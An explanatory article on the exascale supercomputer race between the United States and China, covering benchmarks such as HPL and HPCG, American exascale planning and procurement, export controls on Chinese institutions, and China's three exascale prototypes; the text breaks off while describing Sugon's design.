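# The exascale supercomputer race between the United States and China since 2018

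## What an exaflop is and how supercomputers are ranked

An exascale supercomputer can sustain at least 10^18 (a billion billion) high-precision calculations per second. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first to reach that speed on the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers. By November 2026 the list held five such machines: Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora in the United States, JUPITER Booster in Germany, and LineShine in Shenzhen, which TOP500 (2026) placed first for the second time in a row. The American and Chinese governments had both set out to build exascale machines in the 2010s, and Chinese centres ran some very large ones that they never entered for the list. Comparing the two countries therefore requires knowing how the ranking works and what other evidence exists about the machines outside it.

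### From the processor to the whole machine

The working unit of a supercomputer is the core, a circuit that carries out one stream of instructions. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, has a few dozen to a few hundred cores, each of which can switch quickly between different kinds of work. An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), gives up that flexibility for speed. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Frontier has four GPUs for each CPU. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts the CPU's peak at about 2 trillion operations per second and each GPU's at 53 trillion, so the GPUs supply 99% of the arithmetic.

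Arithmetic units sit idle unless numbers reach them in time. Ordinary memory chips are too slow for this, so designers also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor. HBM capacity is limited. A LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of it, compared with 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Even HBM supplies numbers far more slowly than the cores can process them. By Dongarra's figures, the HBM of one LineShine processor delivers about 4 terabytes per second, or 500 billion eight-byte numbers, while the cores can perform about 60 trillion operations per second. To keep the cores busy, a program has to use each number about 120 times before it fetches another.

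A node is a complete computer made up of one or more processors and their memory. Frontier has 9,408 nodes and LineShine more than 22,000. A specialised network, the interconnect, joins the nodes so that they can work on the same problem. It needs to be fast because nodes often depend on each other's results. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives one to each node, and after every time step each node needs new values from the edges of its neighbours' blocks. A LineShine node exchanges data over the network at about one fortieth of the speed of its own HBM. A message also takes about a microsecond to cross a single link, during which the node could do well over 100 million operations.

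### Why an exaflop needs a precision

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 per second, and an exaflop machine performs 10^18. In everyday use, "exaflop" refers to the rate rather than the number of operations.

An exaflop figure means little unless the precision is also given. Double precision, or FP64, stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits. Scientific simulations mostly use it because small rounding errors accumulate over their many steps. FP32 keeps about seven digits and FP16 about three. BF16, another 16-bit format, keeps roughly one digit fewer than FP16 but covers a much wider range of magnitudes. AI training tolerates this lower precision well. Shorter numbers need smaller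 circuits and less memory traffic, so the same chip can process more of them per second. LineShine's theoretical peak, for example, is 2.7 exaflops in FP64, 5.4 in FP32 and about 11 in FP16.

The choice of precision has a large effect on published claims. In *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance*, the computational physicist Aiichiro Nakano compares three programs that each ran on roughly 10,000 nodes of Aurora. A quantum-mechanical calculation of electrons in materials reached 0.71 exaflops in FP64. A simulation of light acting on matter reached 1.87 exaflops in a mixture of FP64, FP32 and BF16. An AI weather and climate model reached 10.2 exaflops in FP32 and BF16. Precision cannot explain the whole fourteenfold spread, because the programs differ in other ways too. But no FP64 program could have come near 10 exaflops on Aurora, whose theoretical FP64 peak is 1.98 exaflops. A machine is usually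 called exascale if it sustains 10^18 FP64 operations per second on one particular test.

### HPL, step by step

That test is High Performance Linpack, or HPL. It times the solution of n linear equations in n unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n table of random numbers, b is a list of n known values and x is the list of unknowns. The method is the elimination that schools teach. Take 4x + 5y = 13 and 2x + y = 5. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second removes x and leaves −1.5y = −1.5, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 2. HPL does this on an enormous scale:

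1. The operators choose n, normally close to the largest value that fits in memory, and the nodes generate their shares of A and b.
2. The program finds the largest entry in the first column and moves its row to the top. This is partial pivoting, and it avoids division by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors.
3. It subtracts multiples of the top row from every row below, so that the first unknown drops out of them. It then repeats the procedure on the remaining block, which is one row and one column smaller, until a single unknown is left. The outcome is a pair of triangular matrices, L and U, which give the method its name, LU factorisation.
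4. Two quick passes through the triangles produce x, and the program puts x back into the original equations to check its accuracy.

The number of operations is calculated from the number of unknowns, n, rather than counted during the run. When k unknowns remain, the program updates about k^2 entries with one multiplication and one subtraction each, so the step takes about 2k^2 operations. Adding these up for every k from 1 to n gives about (2/3)n^3. The rest of the work grows only with n^2, which is negligible at this size. The speed is this total divided by the running time.

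For LineShine's run in 2026, Dongarra gives n = 37,647,359, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood gives a time of 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours:

- n^3 ≈ 5.336 × 10^22
- (2/3)n^3 ≈ 3.557 × 10^22 operations
- 3.557 × 10^22 ÷ 16,181 ≈ 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second

That is 2.198 exaflops, the published score. The matrix had about 1.4 × 10^15 entries of eight bytes each and took up 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. Netlib's *HPL Frequently Asked Questions* recommends filling about 80% of memory, and LineShine's operators went a little beyond that. A large n makes a machine look faster because the work grows with the cube of n and the data only with its square. This run performed about 25 million operations per matrix entry on average. With that much work per number, a program can easily reach the 120 uses per fetch that LineShine's cores need.

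The formula is fair only if everyone does the work it assumes, so TOP500 requires LU factorisation with partial pivoting, in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) throughout. It bans Strassen's method, a shortcut for multiplying matrices, because programs using it perform fewer operations than the formula counts. It also bans solving in low precision and refining the answer afterwards, and emulating 64-bit arithmetic on integer circuits. The ban on emulation has begun to matter because chip designers now devote more of each processor to low-precision arithmetic for AI. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) point out in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are slower in FP64 than the previous generation, Hopper. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia lists about 200 trillion FP64 operations per second through emulation, but only the native rate of about 33 trillion can count towards a place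 on the list.

### Measured speed and theoretical peak

The HPL score, called Rmax, determines the ranking. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, calculated without running a benchmark by multiplying the number of cores by the clock rate and the number of operations each core can finish per clock tick. TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine with 13,789,440 cores at 1.55 billion ticks per second. Dongarra's figure for a single processor implies 128 FP64 operations per core per tick. Multiplying these numbers gives 2.736 exaflops, which equals the listed Rpeak.

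Real programs run below a machine's theoretical peak, or Rpeak, because cores wait for memory, the network and each other. LineShine reached 80% of its peak on HPL and El Capitan 64%. El Capitan has the higher Rpeak, at 2.821 exaflops, and would still be first if the TOP500 editors sorted by that figure, which they have long resisted doing. In TOP500's *About*, they recall many new systems that were too unstable to complete a Linpack run, so the benchmark is also a first test of reliability. Outsiders cannot tell whether a machine known only by its theoretical peak would have passed.

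### Two other benchmarks, and why the order changes

HPL is unusually easy for computers to run fast, as its critics have said for decades. Dongarra and Heroux (2013), in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, argued that HPL rankings had matched the performance of real applications well in the early 1990s but no longer did. Their example was Titan, the American machine that led the list in November 2012. During its HPL run, the GPUs held all the data and did all the floating-point work, while real applications, when they first moved to Titan, typically ran on the CPUs and offloaded only selected parts to the GPUs. They also warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop on HPL might be to build a machine that scientists would not want.

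Their alternative was HPCG, the High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark. It also solves Ax = b, but with a sparse matrix, whose entries are almost all zero. Such matrices arise when a simulation divides space into a grid and each point depends only on its near neighbours. The program starts from a guess, measures the error, corrects the guess and repeats. In the central step, the processor uses each matrix entry it loads from memory for only one multiplication and one addition. A LineShine processor needs to perform 120 operations per number to stay busy, but here it performs about two. By this rough estimate it cannot exceed 2% of its peak, and the measured figure is 0.8%. In each round the nodes also have to combine their partial sums across the whole machine, so HPCG results depend on network speed as well as memory speed.

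The table compares HPCG and HPL results for the five exascale machines and Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020. The HPL figures come from TOP500's June 2026 list, and the HPCG figures come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | Rmax on HPL (petaflops) | Rpeak (petaflops) | Rmax as share of Rpeak | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 22.00 | 0.8% |
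| El Capitan | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 17.41 | 0.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 14.05 | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% | 5.61 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% | no result | – |
| Fugaku | 442 | 537 | 82% | 16.00 | 3.0% |

Fugaku has less than half of Aurora's speed on HPL but nearly three times its speed on HPCG. Its processors are modest, at about 3.4 trillion operations per second, but each has roughly a terabyte per second of HBM bandwidth. To stay busy, Fugaku's cores therefore need to use each number fetched from memory fewer than 30 times, compared with 120 times for LineShine's. The 2013 warning has held up fairly well, since every exascale machine with an HPCG result uses less than 1% of its peak on that benchmark. Most applications fall somewhere between the two benchmarks, however, so these low percentages don't mean the machines are poor at science,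 and LineShine ranks first on both benchmarks in absolute speed.

HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of HPL, gives higher scores. The program factorises the matrix in low precision, typically 16-bit, which quickly yields a rough answer. It then improves that answer in FP64 until it passes the same accuracy check as in HPL. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, although most of the operations were not done in FP64. Dongarra and Luszczek themselves write that the resulting figures are "not the traditional flop/s". Lockwood is more critical in *HPL MxP* and considers the benchmark lopsided. It generates matrices that are easier to solve than HPL's and skips pivoting, which also reduces the load on the network. An HPL-MxP score is best read as the FP64 speed that a machine would have needed to finish an easier problem in the same time.

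Processors with strong low-precision matrix units, such as AI accelerators, score well on the test. El Capitan ranks first, and LineShine, whose FP16 peak is only four times its FP64 peak, ranks fourth. Fugaku's operators reported an exaflop on this test when the machine scored little more than 0.4 exaflops on HPL, which is one of several reasons why claims to the "first exaflop" conflict.

### Who gets on the list

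The TOP500 began in 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. Its editors have since published a new edition every June and November. To enter, a computing centre or manufacturer submits a description of the machine and its HPL result. The editors check a random sample of entries by asking the supplier to put them in touch with the site, and they reserve the right to verify any result. They exclude machines assembled only to run Linpack and limit how many systems a manufacturer can enter from its own premises. The last machine on the June 2026 list ran at 2.66 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which is far below exascale.

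Submitting a system to TOP500 is voluntary, and TOP500 describes its list as covering the most powerful systems "known to us". Missing systems include intelligence agencies' machines and most of the large AI clusters that companies own, so a machine's absence from the list doesn't show that it is slow or doesn't exist. The editors also complain that politicians treat a rank as a measure of performance on all kinds of computing, when it reflects performance on one kind of problem.

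The Gordon Bell Prize is the best public source on machines that nobody submits for ranking. The computer designer Gordon Bell created it in 1987 to reward scientists who get the most performance from a machine on large scientific computations. The rules in HPCwire's *ACM Gordon Bell Prize Nominations Due April 15* (2016) require detailed measurements from real applications and rule out extrapolated performance. The finalists' papers appear in the proceedings of the yearly SC supercomputing conference, so a team that wants the prize has to describe its hardware.

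The Chinese paper *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of a quantum computer's circuits on a new Sunway machine that has never been on the TOP500. It gives the scale of the largest run (107,520 nodes and 41,932,800 cores), the processor's layout, and each node's memory and memory bandwidth. It reports 1.2 exaflops in single precision (FP32) and 4.4 exaflops in a mixture of single and half precision (FP16). Neither number is an HPL score, and neither makes the machine exascale in the usual sense, but the paper does establish that a very large computer existed and ran a demanding program across nearly 42 million cores. *Presenting the Finalists for the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize* (HPCwire editors, 2024) again lists a new Sunway system among the machines used by the finalists.

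### What governments want them for, and who led before 2018

Nuclear weapons are the oldest reason for building these machines. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, and its weapons laboratories rely on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. One of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California, houses El Capitan. Climate research can use almost any amount of computing, because halving the horizontal spacing of a model's grid quadruples the number of grid columns and usually requires halving the time step, which makes the work about eight times greater. In materials science and chemistry, the computation needed to simulate electrons grows steeply with the number of atoms. Codebreaking is another reason, but it depends mostly on integer operations, which HPL does not measure, and the agencies that do it rarely discuss their equipment.

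A high ranking also brings prestige, and in the years before 2018 most of it went to China. Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology built in Guangzhou, took first place from Titan in June 2013 and held it for six lists in a row. TOP500 (2015) records an Rmax of 33.86 petaflops against an Rpeak of 54.90, from Intel CPUs and accelerators. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, replaced it in June 2016 with 93 petaflops from Chinese-designed processors. TaihuLight's memory was its weak point, and Dongarra's comparison gives it just 0.37 petaflops on HPCG. Researchers still made good use of it, and three of the six Gordon Bell finalists in 2016 had run their calculations on it (SC16, 2016).

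TaihuLight led four lists before Summit, an Oak Ridge machine with IBM CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, overtook it in June 2018 and ended five years of Chinese leadership. Summit reached 122.3 petaflops, about an eighth of an exaflop.

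## The United States plans its exascale machines, 2015 to 2019

When Summit took first place in June 2018, American officials had already spent three years planning the machines that would follow it. Planning formally began on 29 July 2015, when President Barack Obama signed the executive order *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (White House, 2015). Obama asked for an exascale system that would run a range of government applications with about 100 times the performance of the 10-petaflop machines then in use. He named three lead agencies: the Department of Energy for simulation, the Department of Defense for data analysis, and the National Science Foundation for basic science and training. The order provided no funding, which Congress would have to approve each year.

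### The Exascale Computing Project

Two parts of the Department of Energy buy very large computers. The Office of Science pays for open research at laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, near Chicago. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear stockpile and oversees Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. In 2016 the Office of Science and the NNSA set up a joint Exascale Computing Initiative, which covered site preparation, the purchase of the machines, and a separate research programme, the Exascale Computing Project (ECP). ECP's main job was to ensure that scientists would have software that could use the machines when they arrived.

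The Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost $1.8 billion, according to its *Foundations to National Progress*. About 1,000 people from companies and 15 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories took part. According to the project's *Overview of the ECP*, 24 application teams prepared programs for specific problems, including earthquake damage, wind farms and the performance of nuclear weapons. A second group wrote software that many applications share, such as mathematical libraries and programming tools. Heroux (2023), in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools*, counts about 250 people and 70 products in this area and recalls that the group worked before the applications were finished or the computers existed. The hardware area first paid companies for research on processors and whole systems. Later, its staff also tested the project's software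 on the laboratories' machines.

ECP measured success by the speed of applications. *Lattice QCD Application Development within the US DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Brower, Christ and colleagues, 2017) describes the method used by a team that simulated quarks and the force that binds them. The team timed a set of calculations on a fixed share of an existing laboratory machine, then aimed to finish them 50 times faster on the same share of its exascale replacement, through any mixture of better hardware, software and algorithms. The existing machines ran at about 20 petaflops, so 50 times that speed would be an exaflop. But the team stressed that exascale was "not defined in terms of a peak flop rate", so a computer could pass an exaflop on HPL and still miss the project's target.

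The department ran ECP under its rules for large construction projects, with milestones and regular checks of finished work against the plan. Brower and colleagues found this "stricter and more corporation-like" than most academics were used to. They worried that too much management would hamper creativity, but accepted that the project might miss its goals with too little.

### Four obstacles and a power limit

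ECP's director at the time, Paul Messina (2016), in *The Exascale Computing Project*, named four obstacles: parallelism, memory and storage, reliability, and energy.

Parallelism was a problem because clock rates had largely stopped rising, so extra speed had to come from doing more operations at once. A machine running at 1.5 billion ticks per second has to finish about 670 million operations on every tick to reach an exaflop, and a program needs to supply that many independent calculations. Memory, storage and the network also had to keep up.

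ECP set a limit of one fault a week on average. The first design for Argonne's Aurora had about 50,000 nodes. If every node failure stopped a calculation, each node would have to run for an average of 50,000 weeks, or about 960 years, between failures to meet that limit. No manufacturer could promise that, so the software had to recover from many faults without losing the work.

Energy was the obstacle with the clearest number attached. Messina gave a target of 20 to 30 megawatts for the whole machine, which implies the following efficiency:

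- 10^18 operations per second ÷ 30 million watts ≈ 33 billion operations per second per watt
- 10^18 operations per second ÷ 20 million watts = 50 billion operations per second per watt

At the stricter end, each operation could use 20 trillionths of a joule for arithmetic, memory and the network combined.

The machines of 2018 were well short of the efficiency that exascale required. *High-Performance Computing* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, lists Sierra, Summit's sister machine at Livermore, with a theoretical peak of 125.7 petaflops and a power draw of 7.4 megawatts. At that efficiency, 17 billion operations per second per watt, an exaflop would have taken 59 megawatts. Designers had to improve efficiency by a factor of two to three, and by rather more if the exaflop was to be a measured HPL speed, since Sierra's figure is a peak.

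Recent gains in efficiency gave some reason for optimism. Trinity, a 2016 Los Alamos machine, performed 5.5 billion operations per second per watt on the same basis, so Sierra had tripled the figure in about two years. But much of that gain came from moving the arithmetic to GPUs, a change designers could make only once.

ECP paid companies directly to speed up hardware development. In June 2017 the Department of Energy (2017) announced PathForward, which awarded three-year research contracts worth $258 million in total to AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to cover at least 40% of the total cost, which brought the sum to at least $430 million. They worked on memory designs, faster interconnects, reliability and lower energy use. The department hoped to influence the companies' commercial chips as well as the few thousand that a laboratory might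 buy.

### The first Aurora and its replacement

Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore bought their machines jointly, under the name CORAL. The first round, which the Department of Energy announced in November 2014, was worth $525 million and meant to produce three machines well short of an exaflop. Summit and Sierra, which shared a design, cost $325 million. The remaining $200 million was for Aurora, which Intel and Cray were to deliver to Argonne in 2018 with a peak of 180 petaflops, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Introducing Aurora*. The department wanted two different designs because some programs run better on one than the other, and so that a single failure would not stop everything.

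The precaution was sensible, since Intel never delivered the first Aurora. In September 2017 department officials told their scientific advisers that the machine would instead arrive in 2021, with a speed of over an exaflop. Feldman (2017), in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*, speculated that the problem might be the processor, Knights Hill, or that Intel might have put its effort into AI chips. Knights Hill depended on Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process, which was running late. Intel cancelled the processor in November 2017, as WikiChip records, and promised a new design made for exascale. VentureBeat gave another reason, reporting that Intel had dropped the old plan after China revealed that it intended to build an exascale machine by 2020.

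Both accounts are probably partly right. Trouble with the chip would explain why there was no 180-petaflop machine in 2018, and the rivalry helps explain why the department then asked for an exaflop by 2021 instead of accepting the original machine a year or two late.

Intel couldn't simply build a larger version of its original design. The Next Platform calculated that each node would have supplied about 3.6 trillion operations per second, so an exaflop would have taken nearly 280,000 nodes. Feldman put the original machine's power at around 13 megawatts, and at that efficiency an exaflop would have needed about 72 megawatts. The new plan relied on components that Intel had yet to develop, but a review committee saw "a credible path to success" for it.

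### China as an argument for money and speed

The new Aurora was part of a wider push to build exascale machines sooner. In October 2016, Messina still expected the first two by 2023. The Department of Energy's *FY 2018 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed to have at least one running in 2021. It said that American dominance in computing was "under threat from significant new investments in Asia and Europe", and that an earlier date would help the country keep pace.

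Their warnings had become sharper after TaihuLight's debut in 2016. That September, specialists from the department and the National Security Agency (NSA) met to assess the competition. The meeting led to NSA and DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), which has a section on TaihuLight as a marker of Chinese progress. *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC* (Feldman, 2017) quotes the report's main conclusion, that "absent aggressive action" the United States would lose its leadership. According to The Washington Times (2017), the participants feared that falling behind could weaken the American nuclear deterrent and that the United States might misjudge Chinese weapons designed with better computers.

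Oak Ridge's director, Thomas Zacharia, made a similar comparison at a House hearing in January 2018. He testified that TaihuLight was more than five times as powerful as Titan, the top American system, according to insideHPC's *Thomas Zacharia from ORNL Testifies at House Hearing* (2018). The ratio was correct but was a poor measure of what American companies could build, because Titan dated from 2012 and its replacement, Summit, was almost ready. Route Fifty's *Exascale a 'main priority' for DOE* (2018) reports that Zacharia himself told the committee that Summit might well retake first place.

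The department requested $346.6 million for the Office of Science's share of the exascale effort in 2018: $196.6 million for ECP and $150 million for engineering and site preparation at the laboratories. In the same request, it proposed cutting applied mathematics from $42.3 million in 2016 to $30.1 million and computer science from $39.2 million to $29.3 million. Some of the difference was exascale work that had moved to the new budget line, so the cut to basic research was smaller than the drop in these two budgets. The administration then requested $636 million for exascale computing in 2019, according to DatacenterDynamics. *Exascale USA* (Larzelere, 2018) reports that the appropriations committees of both chambers had passed exascale budgets by the end of May 2018.

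Not everyone agreed that the United States was falling behind. The blog post *Losing Our Edge in High Performance Computing?* (2017) quotes TOP500's news service, which judged Chinese supercomputing to be less advanced than China's top systems suggested. In announcing PathForward, the department pointed out that the United States had five of the ten fastest computers and still led in using them. When a House subcommittee took up the government's supercomputing programme, HPCwire (2015) described an older dispute about whether the programme was too small or already wasteful.

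The Exascale Computing Project defined its goal by applications, which partly took account of the objection to racing for a benchmark. Public announcements still focused mostly on exaflops and leadership. The Government Accountability Office cautioned that no single benchmark can capture a system's overall performance.

### CORAL-2 and the three contracts

In April 2018 Energy Secretary Rick Perry opened a second joint purchase, CORAL-2, worth up to $1.8 billion. Its budget was separate from ECP's, which also totaled $1.8 billion. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018), Oak Ridge and Livermore would each receive a $400 million to $600 million machine between 2021 and 2023. Argonne might later get an upgrade or a successor to Aurora, whose exascale version was not part of the new competition.

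The Department of Energy announced its three exascale contracts in 2019, starting with Aurora in March (Department of Energy, 2019), then Frontier in May (Department of Energy, 2019) and El Capitan in August. *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (Department of Energy, 2019) contains the terms for El Capitan.

| Machine | Laboratory | Announced | Companies named | Contract value | Promised speed | Promised date |
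|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, first design | Argonne | April 2015 | Intel, Cray | $200 million | 180 petaflops (peak) | 2018 |
| Aurora, second design | Argonne | March 2019 | Intel, Cray | over $500 million | 1 exaflop | 2021 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | May 2019 | Cray, AMD | over $600 million | over 1.5 exaflops | 2021 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | August 2019 | Cray | $600 million | over 1.5 exaflops | late 2022 |

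IBM and Nvidia, which had supplied the processors for Summit and Sierra, won none of the three contracts. Cray provided the basic architecture and interconnect for every machine, so the variety the department wanted came mainly from the choice of processors. The prices also included some research. AnandTech splits Frontier's price into more than $500 million for the system and $100 million for development.

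The promised speeds are imprecise. The department advertised El Capitan's 1.5 exaflops as "sustained" performance, but GAO lists the same number as a theoretical peak. The two measures can differ widely, as El Capitan's HPL result later showed. GAO also lists a planned power draw of 29.3 megawatts, just under ECP's limit. At peak speed, that would be 51 billion operations per second per watt, three times Sierra's efficiency.

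NNSA estimated that a full, detailed simulation of a weapon took 259 days on Sierra and would take 16 to 32 days on El Capitan. Designers could not wait 259 days, so they sometimes ran coarser simulations and accepted more uncertainty in the results. To guard against another failure like Aurora's, the agency left part of El Capitan's design open until July 2020 so that it could use newer technology, and it planned to decide in early 2022 whether to complete the machine or cancel the contract.

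GAO was much less satisfied with how NNSA had decided to buy El Capitan. The machine was to cost more than NNSA's three previous supercomputers combined, and department policy required a comparison of alternatives before a purchase of that size. The auditors found that NNSA had settled on buying a supercomputer before the comparison began, and that the selection criteria appeared to favour that choice. The cost estimates were incomplete, and the contractor managing the purchase had done the analysis itself, although the rules called for an independent body. GAO concluded that NNSA had no reliable assessment of the other options, but not that the laboratory could do without the machine. NNSA generally agreed with the recommendations, which by then could mostly help only with future purchases.

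## China's three exascale projects and the first American trade restrictions, 2015 to 2021

On 18 February 2015, five months before President Obama ordered an American exascale programme, the Department of Commerce moved to keep American processors out of China's fastest supercomputers. It placed four Chinese institutions on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under American export rules. One was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built Tianhe-2, then first on the TOP500. The other three were the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha, which housed NUDT's machines.

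The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave the reason in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). It stated that NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors and circuit boards. It added that the machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", but published no evidence. The suspicion was plausible, since American weapons laboratories use their own machines in this way, though outsiders have few ways to tell what a general-purpose machine is calculating.

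### What an Entity List entry does

A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the list. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

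From then on, anyone supplying the organisation with an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations needs a licence. For the supercomputing entries, this applies to every such item, including goods that could otherwise go to China freely. The regulations cover American goods and software anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. They also apply to re-exports from other countries and transfers inside China, so a supplier can't avoid them by selling through a middleman. But a listing doesn't freeze an organisation's assets or stop others from buying its products.

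New entries on the list take effect at once, except for shipments already on their way. The bureau explained in 2015 that advance notice would encourage the targets to rush their purchases or set up new names and addresses. In 2019 the bureau said that NUDT had nevertheless kept buying under another name, from four addresses that were not on the list.

A listing's severity depends on how officials treat licence applications. In 2015 they committed to reviewing applications for the four institutions case by case. The later supercomputing entries carry a "presumption of denial", meaning officials will normally refuse.

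### From Intel's chips to China's own

Case-by-case review did not help NUDT much. In 2015 the American government refused Intel a licence to supply new processors for an upgrade that would have roughly doubled Tianhe-2's speed. NUDT instead replaced the machine's Intel accelerators with its own 128-core Matrix-2000, which the American government couldn't withhold. The refusal delayed the upgrade by about two years. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared in 2017 with a theoretical peak of 100.7 petaflops, up from 54.9, and reached about 61 petaflops on HPL. Its main CPUs still came from Intel.

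Chinese processor design predated the 2015 listing. Tianhe-2 had used 4,096 Chinese CPUs since 2013 in its front end, through which users reach the machine. A separate team, Sunway, had built a one-petaflop machine from Chinese processors in 2011, and TaihuLight followed in 2016. But these were exceptions, and 108 of the 109 Chinese systems on the November 2015 TOP500 list used American processor technology.

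### The exascale plan

China's 13th Five-Year Plan, for 2016 to 2020, included a national exascale project. Three teams would each build a small prototype by mid-2018. The Ministry of Science and Technology would then choose two of the teams to build full machines by the end of 2020.

The specification for a full machine was a theoretical peak of one exaflop, at least 10 petabytes of memory and at least 30 billion operations per second per watt. At that efficiency, an exaflop takes about 33 megawatts, slightly more than the American limit of 30. Feldman (2018) pointed out in *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* that the Chinese goal was a peak figure, while most other countries wanted an exaflop on HPL. The plan also set a minimum HPL score of 60% of peak, so a machine could have met the specification with as little as 0.6 exaflops on HPL, well short of exascale in the usual sense.

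Qian Depei, the project's chief scientist, presented the prototypes at the SC18 supercomputing conference in November 2018 and called energy efficiency the hardest problem. He also stressed that the technology had to be "self-controllable", which in practice meant that most or all of the hardware and software should come from China.

The best public account of the funding comes from David Kahaner, whose Asian Technology Information Program follows Asian research for clients that include the American government. Kahaner (2018), in *China Update*, put the ministry's contribution at about $5 million per prototype, and local governments added more because they wanted a prestigious machine in their own city. The only figure for the full machines is too rough to compare closely with American spending. Armstrong (2019), in *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications*, repeats reports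 of "several billion dollars" for the three projects without a breakdown.

### Why China ran three projects at once

The three designs carried different risks. Sunway had a Chinese processor that already worked at full scale but was hard to program. NUDT was developing newer chips, but little about them was public. Sugon, a server company in Beijing, had processors that could run most existing software, but their design came from the American company AMD. The Department of Energy had bought two different designs for much the same reason, to spread the risk.

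Competition was another motive. The Next Platform described the project as an internal contest to produce the country's first exascale machine, and all three prototypes had 512 nodes, which made them easy to compare. Kahaner reported "intense lobbying" and an opaque selection process. He thought the ministry would probably pay for a Sunway machine for science and a second machine for AI, with Sugon more likely than NUDT to get the second contract. He also passed on a rumour that the losing team might receive an official project number but no money.

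The table combines details from Feldman and Kahaner with the target dates that China Daily (2018) reported.

| | Sunway | Tianhe-3 | Sugon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | National Research Center of Parallel Computer, with the Jiangnan Institute in Wuxi | NUDT | Sugon |
| Processors | SW26010, a Chinese design | Chinese Arm-based CPU and accelerator | Hygon x86 CPU, licensed from AMD, and Hygon accelerator |
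| Peak of the prototype | 3.13 petaflops | 3.14 petaflops | 3.18 petaflops |
| Local funding named | Qingdao | none | Shanghai and Shenzhen |
| Target for the full machine | late 2020 or early 2021 | 2020 | end of 2020 (programme deadline) |

### The three designs

Sunway's prototype used the same processor as TaihuLight, the SW26010. The chip has 260 cores in four groups, each with one core to manage the work and 64 to do the arithmetic. The arithmetic cores have no cache to store recently used data automatically, so programmers have to move data in and out of 64 kilobytes of local memory themselves. This design saves circuitry but makes software much harder to write.

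Each node had two processors and performed about 6 trillion operations per second. A Chinese chip replaced the imported network technology used in TaihuLight. Yang Meihong, the director of the supercomputing centre in Jinan where the prototype ran, compared it in China Daily to "a concept car that can run on road". Reaching an exaflop with this design would have taken about 164,000 nodes and, at the prototype's efficiency of 11 billion operations per second per watt, about 91 megawatts. The team therefore needed a new processor, and Kahaner expected one more than three times as fast.

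NUDT disclosed much less about Tianhe-3, which Feldman still called "largely a mystery" after Qian's talk. Kahaner's briefing named a 64-core CPU, the FT-2000+, from the Tianjin company Phytium. The chip uses an instruction set from the British company Arm that is common in phones and increasingly in servers. The Next Platform's *China Navigating The Homegrown Waters For Exascale* named a second chip, the MT-2000+, with many simpler cores. Messages would cross the whole machine in at most four hops, and the full version would give each node a 400-gigabit connection.

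More details had emerged by 2019. Armstrong describes boards with eight CPUs and eight digital signal processors. Digital signal processors were first designed for tasks such as filtering radio signals, and they repeat simple arithmetic very efficiently. Each board would perform 96 trillion operations per second. The full machine would have a peak of 1.29 exaflops, which would require about 13,400 boards, far fewer units than the Sunway prototype's design would have needed.

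Sugon's prototype looked more like an American machine. Each node had two CPUs and two accelerators from Hygon, a Chinese company that AMD partly owned. The CPUs used the x86 instruction set, as Intel's and AMD's do, so research groups could keep using their existing programs. The nodes sat in a liquid that boils at 50 degrees Celsius and carries off heat as it evaporates.

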